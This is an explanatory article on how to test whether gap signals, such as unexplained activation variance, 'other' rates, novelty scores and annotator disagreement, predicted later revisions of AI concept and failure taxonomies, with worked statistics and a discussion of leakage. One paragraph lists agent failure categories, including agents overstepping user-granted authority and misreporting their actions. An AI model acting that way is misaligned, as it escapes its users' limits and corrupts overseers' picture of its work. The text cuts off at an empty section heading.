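# Backtesting gap signals against later revisions of AI concept taxonomies

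## What gap signals and taxonomy revisions are

A concept taxonomy is a maintained list of named concepts, often in a hierarchy, that describes what an AI model represents internally or how AI systems behave and fail. Interpretability researchers use these lists to label the parts of a model, and safety teams and public databases use them to sort failures and incidents. A list can fall behind the systems it describes, so its maintainers watch for signs that something is missing. A gap signal is a measurement meant to provide such a sign. It can measure model activity that the listed concepts don't explain, cases that fit no category, cases unlike any seen before, or disagreement among annotators labeling the same case.

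A revision is a recorded change to the list between two releases. The obvious test of a gap signal is whether it rose before the revisions. A backtest runs this test on old data by computing the signal from what was available at a past date and scoring it against what happened afterwards. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a backtest for the successive releases of an AI taxonomy. The evidence therefore has to be indirect, drawn from statistical reasoning, classifications in other fields with many past versions, the few AI taxonomies that have revision records, and experiments in which the researchers know which concept is missing.

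### Lists from inside and outside a model

Some taxonomies come out of a model's internals. When a language model processes text, each layer turns every word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, its activation. Single positions in that list, the neurons, tend to respond to several concepts at once, which is why researchers turned to learned dictionaries. (That premise is now in dispute: in October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire estimated that about 70% of a sample of neurons in an early model have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.)

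The usual tool for learning a dictionary is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large stock. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain how it works. An encoder turns the activation x into a list z, usually much longer, in which almost every number is zero. A decoder then multiplies each nonzero number by a learned direction and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂:

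z = encoder(x)

x̂ = Wz + b

The columns of W are the learned directions and b is a fixed offset. Training makes the difference between x and x̂ small while keeping z sparse, either by penalising large values in z or by keeping only the K largest. Each position in z is a latent. Nobody picks the concepts beforehand. Researchers label a latent by collecting texts on which its value is high and asking a language model what the texts have in common. For example, a latent labelled "Byzantine Empire" has high values on passages about Byzantine art, riots in Constantinople, and French and Spanish mentions of the eastern emperor. The latents and their labels make up the taxonomy. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released dictionaries of this sort for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models.

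Other taxonomies describe behaviour from outside. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) presents MANDATE, a taxonomy built from 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. It has 23 categories of failure in seven groups, including overstepping the authority the user gave, misreporting what the agent did, and using up time and computing power without making progress. Taxonomies for public incidents are broader. The MIT AI Risk Repository sorts harms into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, hosts that taxonomy and several others. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) attributes the hosting of multiple taxonomies to an assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently.

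### The four signals and their formulas

The residual is the part of a model's internal activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, x − x̂. Its usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained:

unexplained variance = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the dictionary does no better than using the average activation as the reconstruction.

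A low score can mislead because, in many language models, a few huge activations put most of the variance in a single direction. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction well gets a low score even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. A gap signal for such a model should exclude that direction.

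Even then, the residual is a mixture, and only the features that the dictionary never learned are a gap in the taxonomy. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, the residual can contain such features, often unlearned because they are rare, as well as dense structure that no sum of a few entries captures well. Fitting also adds errors, such as when the sparsity penalty shrinks the values of otherwise correct latents.

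The out-of-category rate is simpler to compute:

out-of-category rate = cases assigned to no existing category, or to "other" ÷ all cases

Labels such as "other" can hold items that don't point to a missing category. The failure analysis in *KLEAR* (2026), an evaluation of language models in Korean, sorts 5,808 wrong answers into 13 types. Only one answer (0.02%) fits none of them, but "other errors" holds 650 (11%) because it also includes invalid outputs and defective questions. In *CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark for debugging graphics-chip code, "unclassified" can mean that several categories matched at once, which is closer to the opposite of a missing category. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of maths tutoring, "not applicable" covers transcripts with too little evidence for any diagnosis.

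The annotator's instructions also affect how often "other" is used. *CocoaBench* (2026), a test of digital agents, had a language model sort the failures, and the model used the "other" code in fewer than 0.5% of runs. But its prompt told it to include a category whenever a failure even partly matched, so the low figure is weak evidence that the list was complete. The signal should work best when a taxonomy is badly out of date. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of an incident list organised by technology and drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other" in such a list.

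Novelty is a measure of how unlike earlier cases a new case is. It needs an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar cases close together. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) scores each case against the k known cases most similar to it:

novelty(x) = 1 − average cosine similarity between x and its k nearest known cases

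Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a familiar case, whose similarity is near 1, has a gap score near 0. With k = 1, a single stray example in the records is enough to make a new case look familiar. A variant measures the distance to each known category as a whole and uses the smallest. For a cluster of new cases, one can average the scores.

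Disagreement needs a correction for luck, since two annotators who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, compares the share of cases on which two annotators agree, pₒ, with the share on which they would agree by chance, pₑ, given how often each of them uses each category:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

disagreement signal = 1 − κ = (1 − pₒ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give an example in which two obstetricians each judge 20 fetal heart-rate recordings as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.85. One calls 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so chance would produce agreement of 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is therefore 0.69 and the disagreement signal is 0.31, meaning the two disagree about a third as often as they would by chance.

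The correction matters most when one label dominates. *Demo* (2025) compares three language models as annotators, and on one label all three answered "false" nearly every time. Raw agreement was high, but kappa was low because the models did not agree on which answers were the exceptions. Cohen's kappa covers only two annotators who each choose exactly one category. Fleiss' kappa allows more annotators, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) extends it to cases with several labels and to categories in a hierarchy, both of which failure taxonomies often need.

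### Kinds of revision, and what might precede them

| Revision | What happens to the list | What could plausibly precede it |
|---|---|---|
| Add | A new concept enters | A high residual, out-of-category rate or novelty, concentrated in cases that resemble each other |
| Split | One concept becomes two or more | A distinct cluster inside one category; disagreement about what the category covers |
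| Merge | Two concepts become one | Disagreement between those two categories, with a low out-of-category rate |
| Redefine | A concept stays but its boundary moves | Disagreement near the boundary; unmatched cases just outside it |
| Remove | A concept leaves | Probably none of the four signals; the concept falls out of use |

If a taxonomy has separate categories for ignoring an instruction and misreading one, but annotators cannot tell the two apart, they will often disagree about which applies. The out-of-category rate will stay at zero because every case still fits a category. The solution is to merge the two categories or write a sharper rule for distinguishing them. A single kappa for the whole taxonomy could hide the problem, which is a reason to compute kappa for each category.

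*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaMAST, a system that automates this matching of signals to revisions. It uses language models to write a failure taxonomy from the records of an agent's runs, and four models then label further records with it. If their average agreement, measured by kappa, stays below 0.75, the system merges codes that overlap, adds codes for failures that nothing covers, and relabels codes whose boundaries have drifted. The same edits can continue after the taxonomy goes into use. Of 32 taxonomies with a measurable first round of refinement, 21 shrank, nine kept their size and two grew. A taxonomy can gain codes even as it shrinks. In a run on olympiad maths problems, refinement introduced new codes on three occasions while the list fell from 36 codes to 16, so a backtest that looked only at the list's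 length would have missed these additions.

Human teams respond to similar cues. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of failures in multi-agent systems, three annotators labelled 536 cases, and their kappa on one of the four categories was only 0.374. The disagreement came from an unclear boundary around repeated or stalled progress. The team wrote an explicit decision rule for that boundary, which redefined the category without adding a new one. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) attributes its early agreement of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 mainly to ambiguous boundary cases and inconsistent readings of the failure types.

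Six of the 23 categories in the final version of MANDATE came from a direct search for failures that its first list did not cover. Mittal and colleagues drafted that list from 120 posts, then gave it to a language model along with increasingly large samples of the collection, one of them 16,350 posts, and asked for failures missing from the list. The lead author reviewed every candidate.

None of this counts as a successful prediction, because these teams revised the list in response to the signal. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes five rounds of adding, merging and clarifying categories, after which kappa was 0.85. In *CangjieBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, the first author merged and split error categories until no large cluster remained unlabelled. When a team revises until the signal disappears, the procedure guarantees that the signal precedes the revision.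 A useful backtest needs revisions that people made for other reasons, or at least without looking at the signal.

For learned dictionaries, the difficulty is deciding what counts as a revision. Delisle and Tan cite an earlier finding that two dictionaries trained on the same model and data, from different random starting points, share only about 30% of their latents. A latent that first appears in a new release may therefore be an addition or an accident of training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also recounts how a wider dictionary can replace one latent with several narrower ones, such as context-specific versions of a latent for the apostrophe. This looks like a split even though the model has not changed.

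### From a signal to a missing concept

A signal can measure something real without showing that the taxonomy needs a new concept. The most ordinary alternative explanation is labelling error. Annotators tire or skim, and classifiers miss things. The classifier that Mittal and colleagues used to count failures found, on average across labels, 66% of the cases that human annotators had settled on. Many of the posts it left unmatched would therefore belong in existing categories and would not be evidence of a gap.

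*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on a literature review and interviews with people who run annotation projects, distinguishes five sources of trouble: annotators who do not follow instructions, ambiguous instructions, data that hold too little information, judgements that depend on personal values, and annotators from the wrong population. It lists changing the annotation scheme as a possible remedy for only two of them, ambiguous instructions and value-dependent judgements. For the rest it suggests retraining, better data or different annotators. Several interviewees also warned that high agreement does not imply correct labels. The disagreement signal can therefore also miss a gap, because kappa stays high if every annotator files a new kind of failure under the same old heading.

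A change in who uses a product can produce novel inputs without any new concept. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) distinguishes a new class from a known class with unusual features. It tests the first case with a network trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and then shown 6 to 9. Launching an AI product in a new country would probably produce many examples of the second case, as people ask for familiar things in unfamiliar words. The distance formula gives both cases a high score.

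A gap signal can also be noise. With 200 cases a month and a true out-of-category rate of 1%, about one month in seven will have four or more unmatched cases by chance, which is at least double the average. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly distinguishes systematic from random disagreement among annotators. Only systematic disagreement has a pattern that a change to the category list could address.

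The evidence therefore has to show whether the signal rises before revisions, whether it stays low when no revision follows, and whether it rises in the same area that is later revised. The second test is needed because a signal that is always high would pass the first and still be useless. To pass the third, a rise among privacy incidents, for example, should come before a change to the privacy categories and not to another branch of the list.

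## How to score a signal against a few past revisions

A young taxonomy has few revisions, so a backtest can score a signal against only a handful of events. With so few events, a slightly different threshold or matching rule can turn a failure into a success. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes many of the same problems in backtests of language models as forecasters.

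### The steps of a backtest

For a gap signal, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a past date and restore the taxonomy, the cases, their labels and the classifier as they stood then. Include categories that the maintainers have since removed.
2. Compute the signal from this frozen material alone.
3. Before opening any later release, write down the prediction window and the threshold above which the signal counts as a warning.
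4. List the later revisions and match them to the warnings, using a rule written down at the same time as the threshold.
5. Score a simple baseline, such as category size, in exactly the same way.

One AI taxonomy has already gone through the first steps of this backtest. For *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, researchers at the University of Birmingham froze their list of 65 failure types, then used it to sort 69 failure records from 12 studies found in a later search. Sixty-eight records fitted an existing type. The other described "context collapse", which the researchers consider a possible new type. The out-of-category rate was 1.4%. Finishing the backtest would mean waiting for the next version of the list and checking whether it adds a type for context collapse or changes elsewhere.

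The prediction window has to allow for how often maintainers revise the taxonomy. If a team reviews its list every spring, a signal that rises in May might not lead to a revision for almost a year, and a six-month window would count it as a false alarm. A ten-year window would count most signals as correct, even uninformative ones, because most categories will change eventually. Even a well-chosen window will count a correct warning as false if maintainers never made the needed change.

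A researcher can choose the threshold on early releases, as long as the score comes from later ones. *Predicting the Extension of Biomedical Ontologies* (Pesquita and Couto, 2012) did this with the Gene Ontology, a large catalogue of what genes do. Pesquita and Couto trained a classifier on measurements from older versions and the changes that followed, then moved every date forward and tested it on changes it had not seen. Holding back a random part of the old data is a weaker check. *Release Early, Release Often* (Meroño-Peñuela, Guéret and Schlobach, 2015) predicted changes to the categories of DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. Its predictions scored 0.98 out of 1 on held-back parts of the training data but 0.67 on the next version.

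Category size is a hard baseline to beat because large categories receive more cases and more attention, and contain more that a maintainer could split. In one of Pesquita and Couto's tests, the number of terms beneath a term predicted its growth almost as well as their best combination of measurements. A gap signal that merely rises in large categories gives maintainers no information beyond the size of each category.

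### Whole releases or single categories

The unit of prediction can be a whole release. Each interval between two releases gives one data point, which records whether the signal passed its threshold before the release and whether the release changed the list. This suits a signal that exists only as one number for the whole taxonomy, such as an overall out-of-category rate. But six releases give only five intervals, and there may be none without changes to compare with, because maintainers have little reason to publish a release that changes nothing. One way around the missing comparison is to predict only large releases, say those that change at least three categories, with the cutoff again fixed in advance.

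The other unit is the category-interval, which is one category in one release interval. Forty categories over five intervals give 200 of them. Scoring by category-interval tests whether the signal predicts where a revision happens as well as when.

This finer unit needs a separate signal value for each category. Disagreement is easy to split this way because researchers can compute kappa one category at a time. Unmatched cases belong to no category, so somebody has to assign each one to the category or branch it most resembles. New concepts also have no earlier signal of their own, because their categories did not exist yet. A sensible rule is to assign each addition to the branch that receives it and check that branch for an earlier signal. The matching rule should also cover renaming. Otherwise, a release that rewords 20 labels without changing any category boundaries would count as 20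 revisions.

### A worked example

A hypothetical taxonomy with 40 categories and five release intervals has 200 category-intervals. The maintainers revised the category in 12 of them, and the signal passed its threshold in 30, including 8 of those 12.

| | Revision followed | No revision followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| No warning | 4 | 166 | 170 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

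Four figures describe the result:

precision = 8 ÷ 30 = 27%

recall = 8 ÷ 12 = 67%

base rate = 12 ÷ 200 = 6%

false-positive rate = 22 ÷ 188 = 12%

Precision is the share of warnings that came before a revision, and recall is the share of revisions that came after a warning. The false-positive rate is the share of category-intervals without a revision in which the signal gave a warning. At a base rate of 6%, thirty category-intervals picked at random would contain about 1.8 revisions on average (30 × 0.06), so a precision of 27% is more than four times as good as chance.

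Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, gives a very different impression. The signal was right in 8 + 166 = 174 of 200 cases, or 87%. A forecaster who always predicted no change would be right in 188, or 94%, without finding a single revision. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives a smaller example with two sets of 20 items. Accuracy is 60% on both sets, but precision drops from 60% to 33% when the share of positives falls from a half to a quarter.

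The signal should also be compared with a baseline that uses only category size. Suppose that flagging the six largest categories in every interval, also 30 warnings in all, would have caught 6 of the 12 revisions, compared with the signal's 8. If both methods caught the same 5, the signal caught 3 that the baseline missed, and the baseline caught 1 that the signal missed. Only those 4 revisions separate the two methods, and four tosses of a fair coin would favour the signal at least this strongly 5 times in 16, or 31% of the time. In this example, the signal clearly beats random guessing, but the evidence is too weak to say with confidence that it beats picking the categories with the most cases.

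### What the ROC area adds

Precision, recall and the false-positive rate all depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more revisions but raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under the curve summarizes the plot in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen category-interval with a revision had a higher signal than a randomly chosen one without, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

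In the worked example, the area is easy to compute if the signal has only two values, high and low. Pairing each of the 12 revised category-intervals with each of the 188 quiet ones makes 2,256 pairs. The revised category-interval has the higher signal in 8 × 166 = 1,328 pairs, and the two tie in 8 × 22 + 4 × 166 = 840 pairs.

ROC area = (1,328 + 840 ÷ 2) ÷ 2,256 = 0.77

This number stays the same however rare revisions are, provided that recall and the false-positive rate do not change. That helps when comparing taxonomies, but it hides how many false alarms the maintainers would have to read. If only 1% of category-intervals led to a revision, the area would still be 0.77, while precision would fall to about 5%:

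precision = (0.67 × 0.01) ÷ (0.67 × 0.01 + 0.12 × 0.99) ≈ 0.05

About 19 warnings in 20 would then be false. Saito and Rehmsmeier therefore recommend plotting precision against recall when positives are rare. Random scores give an area under that curve equal to the base rate, which is 0.06 in the worked example, so the chance level differs between datasets with different base rates.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the choice between the ROC area and the precision-recall area should depend on how people will use the scores. They reject the common view that rarity alone makes the precision-recall area the better measure. They prove that correcting any ranking mistake improves the ROC area by the same amount, while the precision-recall area improves more when the mistake is near the top of the ranking. Maintainers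 with time to review 30 categories care mostly about the top 30, so precision among those 30 is the figure to report. A researcher comparing four signals with no particular use in mind has less reason to favour the top, so the ROC area is the fairer summary.

Publishing several measures makes it harder to report only the one that makes a signal look best. Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues report an average F-measure (which combines precision and recall) of 0.92 across 134 web vocabularies, but an average ROC area of 0.57, which is barely above chance.

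### How later knowledge spoils a test

All these figures assume that the signal contains nothing from after the freeze date, which is hard to guarantee when a language model does the sorting. For example, a 2026 model sorting 2024 incidents under a 2024 taxonomy may have been trained on the 2025 revision and on articles explaining why the old categories were inadequate. The model could then answer "other" for exactly the incidents that later got their own category, and the out-of-category rate would seem to have predicted the revision.

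Checking the code does not help, because a model can learn about the future from its training data even if the program feeds it only material from the time (*Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, 2026). Telling the model to ignore later events also fails, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models cannot reliably judge which parts of their knowledge are too recent. That paper's method breaks the model's reasoning into claims, checks the date of each, and has the model try again without the late ones.

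Published training cutoffs are only a rough guide to how recent a model's information is. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o that its knowledge ended in November 2023, one month after the official cutoff. The model then gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that took place that November. Without the prompt, its answer had been that it had no record of such a meeting. They note that the date may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. They consider a model's release date a strict upper limit on how recent its information can be, unless the provider later adds facts to its system prompt. For a backtest, the safe choice is a classifier released before the freeze date. However, older models tend to make more labelling errors, which add noise to every signal that depends on the labels.

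Even a little leakage can distort a score badly. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leaked forecast as a blend of the honest forecast and the true outcome, with weight w on the outcome. If forecasts receive a penalty equal to their squared error, leakage shrinks the penalty to (1 − w)² of its honest size, so the share of the penalty that disappears is:

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w)

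If a forecaster without leaked information gives a category a 20% chance of revision and the revision happens, the penalty is 0.8² = 0.64. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the penalty falls by three quarters, to 0.4² = 0.16.

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores before and after its training cutoff, on the theory that leakage can only raise the scores before it. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, because models legitimately know more about the period close to their cutoff. Auditors read this pattern as leakage. Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not prove that a backtest is free of leakage either.

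Outside information is needed to tell whether a model predicted a revision or had already read about it. One option is to look for a sudden jump in errors at the model's known cutoff date, since accuracy that doesn't depend on having seen the outcomes should decline gradually. Another is to run a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes and subtract its change in performance from the first model's. This second option fits taxonomies fairly well. A researcher could compute the signal with both an old and a new classifier and check whether the new one does better only on revisions it could have read about. The old classifier need not be as good, because constant differences cancel. With a dozen revisions, the comparison would be very noisy.

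Embeddings can leak later knowledge into the novelty signal. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018, and the city's virology institute featured prominently, probably because the search engine's ranking reflected what people had since learned to care about. Similarly, a recent embedding model could place early examples of a now-famous AI failure in a neat cluster that no tool of the period would have found. Paleka and colleagues suggest using older embedding models or simple word counts to avoid this kind of leak in search, and both would also work for novelty.

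### Relabelled cases and responsive maintainers

When maintainers add a category, they often move earlier cases into it, and the old labels are easily lost. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* relabeled earlier cases whenever a category was added, split, merged or renamed during development, so that the final dataset would follow a single version of the codebook. This is good practice for a dataset, but it erases the old labels, which a backtest needs. Cases that once fitted no category now have one, so anyone who recomputes the old out-of-category rate from today's file will no longer see the gap. This error can make a good signal look useless, whereas leakage through a classifier makes a signal look too good.

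Finance has a well-known version of the problem. Paleka and colleagues cite Enron, which drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many data collections then no longer carried the original figures. To avoid this with taxonomies, researchers need to keep dated copies of the labels as well as the category list. They also need the date each case entered the collection, because a database may add an incident years after it happened.

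A third failure is circularity, which arises when maintainers revise because the signal rose. *ATLAS* (Lu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, a system that builds a taxonomy of software projects. One language model designs the categories and another assigns projects to them. If even one project in a batch fits nowhere, the system revises the design. It first adds categories, then rewrites definitions if that does not reduce the unmatched share, and as a last resort replaces the whole basis on which it divided the projects. An out-of-category rate would "predict" these revisions almost perfectly because it triggers them.

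The signal's influence on revisions is harder to see when the maintainers are human. Release notes sometimes give the reason for a change, so a researcher can exclude revisions that the signal prompted. A novelty score computed years after the revisions avoids the problem.

The choice of taxonomy can also leak the answer. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a question asked in 2021: would Queen Elizabeth II live to be 100? A test set built in 2025 from resolved questions can include it only if the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Choosing a taxonomy because it had a famous overhaul is a similar mistake. It guarantees a revision in the sample, which inflates the base rate and therefore the precision of any warning. A fairer sample would take every taxonomy that met some rule at the freeze date, including those that were never revised.

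### What a handful of revisions can show

Consider a clean backtest in which the signal rose before four of five revisions. Recall is 80%, but with so few events the true figure could be far from that. The standard tool here is the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval, which contains every value of the true recall that the data do not rule out. Its lower end is the recall r at which four or more successes in five would happen only 2.5% of the time:

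5r⁴(1 − r) + r⁵ = 0.025, which gives r ≈ 0.28

At the upper end, four or fewer successes would happen 2.5% of the time:

1 − r⁵ = 0.025, which gives r ≈ 0.99

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 28% to 99%. The result is compatible with a signal that misses most revisions and with one that misses hardly any. Even five out of five would give a lower limit of 48%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (2025) explains that the exact interval is often wider than necessary because it is guaranteed to contain the true value at least 95% of the time.

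The same calculation gives the worked example a recall between 35% and 90% and a precision between 12% and 46%. The whole precision interval lies above the 6% base rate, which is encouraging if the 200 category-intervals are independent. The calculation also shows that the Birmingham team's frozen test, with one unmatched record in 69, is compatible with a true out-of-category rate anywhere from 0.04% to about 8%.

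The test needs quiet intervals too, since a signal that is always high has perfect recall. Say that the signal rose before four of five revised intervals and one of five quiet ones. Fisher's exact test asks how often a result at least this favourable would occur if the five warnings had fallen at random among the ten intervals. There are 252 ways to place five warnings in ten intervals. In 25 of them, four warnings land on revised intervals and one on a quiet interval, and in one more all five land on revised intervals:

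p = (25 + 1) ÷ 252 ≈ 0.10

The difference between 80% and 20% is not significant at the usual 5% level, but one more correct result would have made it so. If the signal had risen before all five revised intervals, or before none of the quiet ones, p would have been 0.024. A conclusion that depends on a single interval also depends on every judgement about that interval, such as whether a reworded definition counts as a revision.

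Trying several versions of the test makes matters worse. Four signals, three thresholds and two prediction windows give 24 combinations. If none of the signals works and the combinations are independent, the chance that at least one passes at the 5% level is:

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

The true risk is usually lower because real combinations overlap: a category that passes a high threshold also passes a low one. But it remains well above 5%, and readers cannot correct for it unless they know how many versions the researcher tried. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of attempts, which lowers the significance cutoff to 0.0021. With ten intervals, even a perfect signal, with warnings before all five revisions and none before the quiet intervals, has a p-value of 1 ÷ 252 = 0.004, so no result on a dataset of that size could meet the corrected cutoff. The practical solution is to name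 one signal, one threshold and one window as the main test and to label everything else exploratory.

Then there is the question of what counts as one event. The 12 revisions in the worked example might have come from a single release in which a new lead maintainer reorganised one branch. Fisher's test on the 200 category-intervals gives a p-value of about 0.00003, but that figure treats the 12 changes as separate pieces of evidence. A common adjustment uses the correlation between the changes, ρ:

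effective number of events = 12 ÷ (1 + 11ρ)

With ρ = 0 there are 12 events, with ρ = 0.5 there are fewer than two, and with ρ = 1 there is one. If only one of the five releases contained any revisions, a signal with no information would still have a one in five chance of peaking in the right interval, so no test of timing could produce a p-value below 0.20, however many categories changed. The signal might still have picked out the right branch, but that too would count as one success, not 12.

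Statisticians often handle such clustering by resampling whole clusters instead of individual records. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* resampled papers and software projects because many of its failure records came from the same paper or project. For one comparison between the two sources, this widened the interval only from 41 to 54 percentage points to 41 to 56. But that study had 229 software projects, and resampling five releases would mostly reshuffle the same one or two important events.

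### What each remedy costs

Scoring each category in each interval between releases, instead of each release as a whole, turns five data points into 200 and lets you test whether a signal predicts where the taxonomy changes. The 200 points carry less information than 200 independent ones would, because the same 40 categories appear five times each and neighbouring categories tend to change together. Pesquita and Couto found that new Gene Ontology terms often arrive in groups, and that predicting exactly which term would gain a child was much harder than predicting which branch would grow. Branches may therefore be the best compromise for AI taxonomies too. Finer units also require more record keeping, because every revision needs a location and every signal needs a value for each branch at each date.

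Pooling several taxonomies is the most direct way to collect more separate events. If two taxonomies both show the four-of-five and one-of-five pattern, the combined p-value falls from 0.10 to about 0.012. With ten taxonomies of five revisions each, and a warning before 40 of the 50 revisions, the interval for recall would narrow to between 66% and 90%. These figures assume the taxonomies are independent, which they aren't if one team copies another's revision.

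Pooling taxonomies can also make a useless signal look predictive. Suppose two taxonomies have 100 category-intervals each. In the first, the signal gives 50 warnings and the maintainers make 20 revisions, 10 with a warning and 10 without, so a warning doesn't make a revision more likely. In the second, the signal gives 10 warnings and the maintainers make no revisions. After pooling, revisions follow 10 of the 60 warnings (17%) but only 10 of the 140 category-intervals without one (7%). A warning seems to more than double the chance of a revision, but only because the first taxonomy has more warnings and more revisions. Comparing categories within each taxonomy before combining the results avoids this error.

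A pooled precision-recall area has a related weakness. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups in which 5% and 1% of cases were positive, and found that choosing improvements by this measure favoured the 5% group. In one version, the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Applied to taxonomies, the measure would favour signals that suit the most frequently revised list. A single threshold may not transfer between taxonomies either. Cemri and colleagues generated failure taxonomies for six domains and found that any two shared, on average, only 14% of their combined codes. An out-of-category rate of 3% could be alarming for one list and ordinary for another, so measuring each signal against its own taxonomy's past is safer.

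Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues recommend more frequent releases because shorter gaps between versions made changes to web vocabularies easier to predict with most of their methods. Frequent releases also date each revision more precisely, but they do not create more revisions. Spread over 60 monthly releases, the 12 revisions of the worked example would occupy 12 of 2,400 category-intervals, a base rate of 0.5%. At the same recall and false-positive rate, the signal would give 287 warnings, of which 8 would be right, a precision of 3%. Pesquita and Couto had too few positive examples for this reason when they tried monthly versions of the Gene Ontology. Frequent releases also make work for users, because every release can break comparisons with results under the old list.

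Automated taxonomies could supply many releases. The system that Cemri and colleagues built can revise its list repeatedly while it searches for a better agent. It starts a round of revision when the agent's score stops improving, so the timing does not depend directly on any gap signal. The content of the revision does, because the system looks through recent failures for ones that its codes do not cover. A backtest on these releases could fairly test whether novelty rises before a revision, but not whether unmatched failures predict which codes appear.

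The gold standard, according to Paleka and colleagues, is to record predictions before the outcome exists and then wait. This prevents leakage from later training data, relabelling and hindsight in the choice of taxonomy. The log should contain the taxonomy version, a copy of the data, the code, the threshold, the window, the matching rule and the baseline's own forecast. Probabilities are more useful than plain warnings. In the worked example, giving every category the base rate of 6% would produce an average squared error of 0.056, while giving 27% to those with a warning and 2% to the rest would produce 0.049. That comparison favours the second forecast because its probabilities come from the same data used to score them. Scoring them on the next release would be a proper test.

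Even a logged forecast can become circular, because maintainers who read it may act on it. It should therefore stay sealed until the release is out. The author can publish a cryptographic hash of the file, which reveals nothing about its contents but lets readers confirm later that nobody altered it.

The bigger drawback of logging is the time it takes. At the worked example's rate of 12 revisions in five intervals, a taxonomy released once a year would take about 21 years to supply 50 revisions, while ten such taxonomies together would take about two. Logging therefore makes most sense when revisions are pooled across taxonomies, and old releases are most useful for choosing the signal and threshold to log.

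Anyone who monitors a signal continuously also needs to account for repeated checks. Twelve independent monthly checks at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) address a closely related problem, deciding when tests of an AI system have made an unseen type of failure sufficiently unlikely. They imagine a gambler who bets, case after case, that new failure types have become rare. While new types are still common, the gambler cannot expect to profit, so a large profit at any moment is evidence that they are rare. The resulting limit on the probability of a new failure type remains valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. On real coding sessions, it was tighter than a standard estimate corrected for repeated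 checks.

The basic guarantee assumes that cases are independent draws from a fixed population. An extension allows test cases from a different population, but only if the difference is known. Incident reports meet neither condition when the products and their users keep changing. Until a method exists for that setting, it is simpler to read the signal once per release, on a date chosen beforehand.

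## Retrospective studies of classifications with long version histories

Researchers have run a few backtests on classifications from biology, medicine and the web, which have many dated releases. *Evolution of biomedical ontologies and mappings* (Groß, Pruski and Rahm, 2016) surveyed how biomedical classifications change and named only two studies that predict which parts of one will grow. One, by Pesquita and Couto, covers the Gene Ontology. The other, *Temporal Classifiers for Predicting the Expansion of Medical Subject Headings* by Tsatsaronis, Varlamis and colleagues, covers MeSH, the list of topics that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index medical articles.

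These studies, and the few others like them, predict revisions from the size, position and use of each category. None of them tests a residual, an out-of-category rate, a novelty signal or a disagreement signal. They still show how predictable revisions are, which provides a baseline for a gap signal to beat. The closest evidence on the out-of-category rate comes from psychiatry, whose main diagnostic manual has long had labels for patients who fit no named disorder.

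### Exact terms and whole branches

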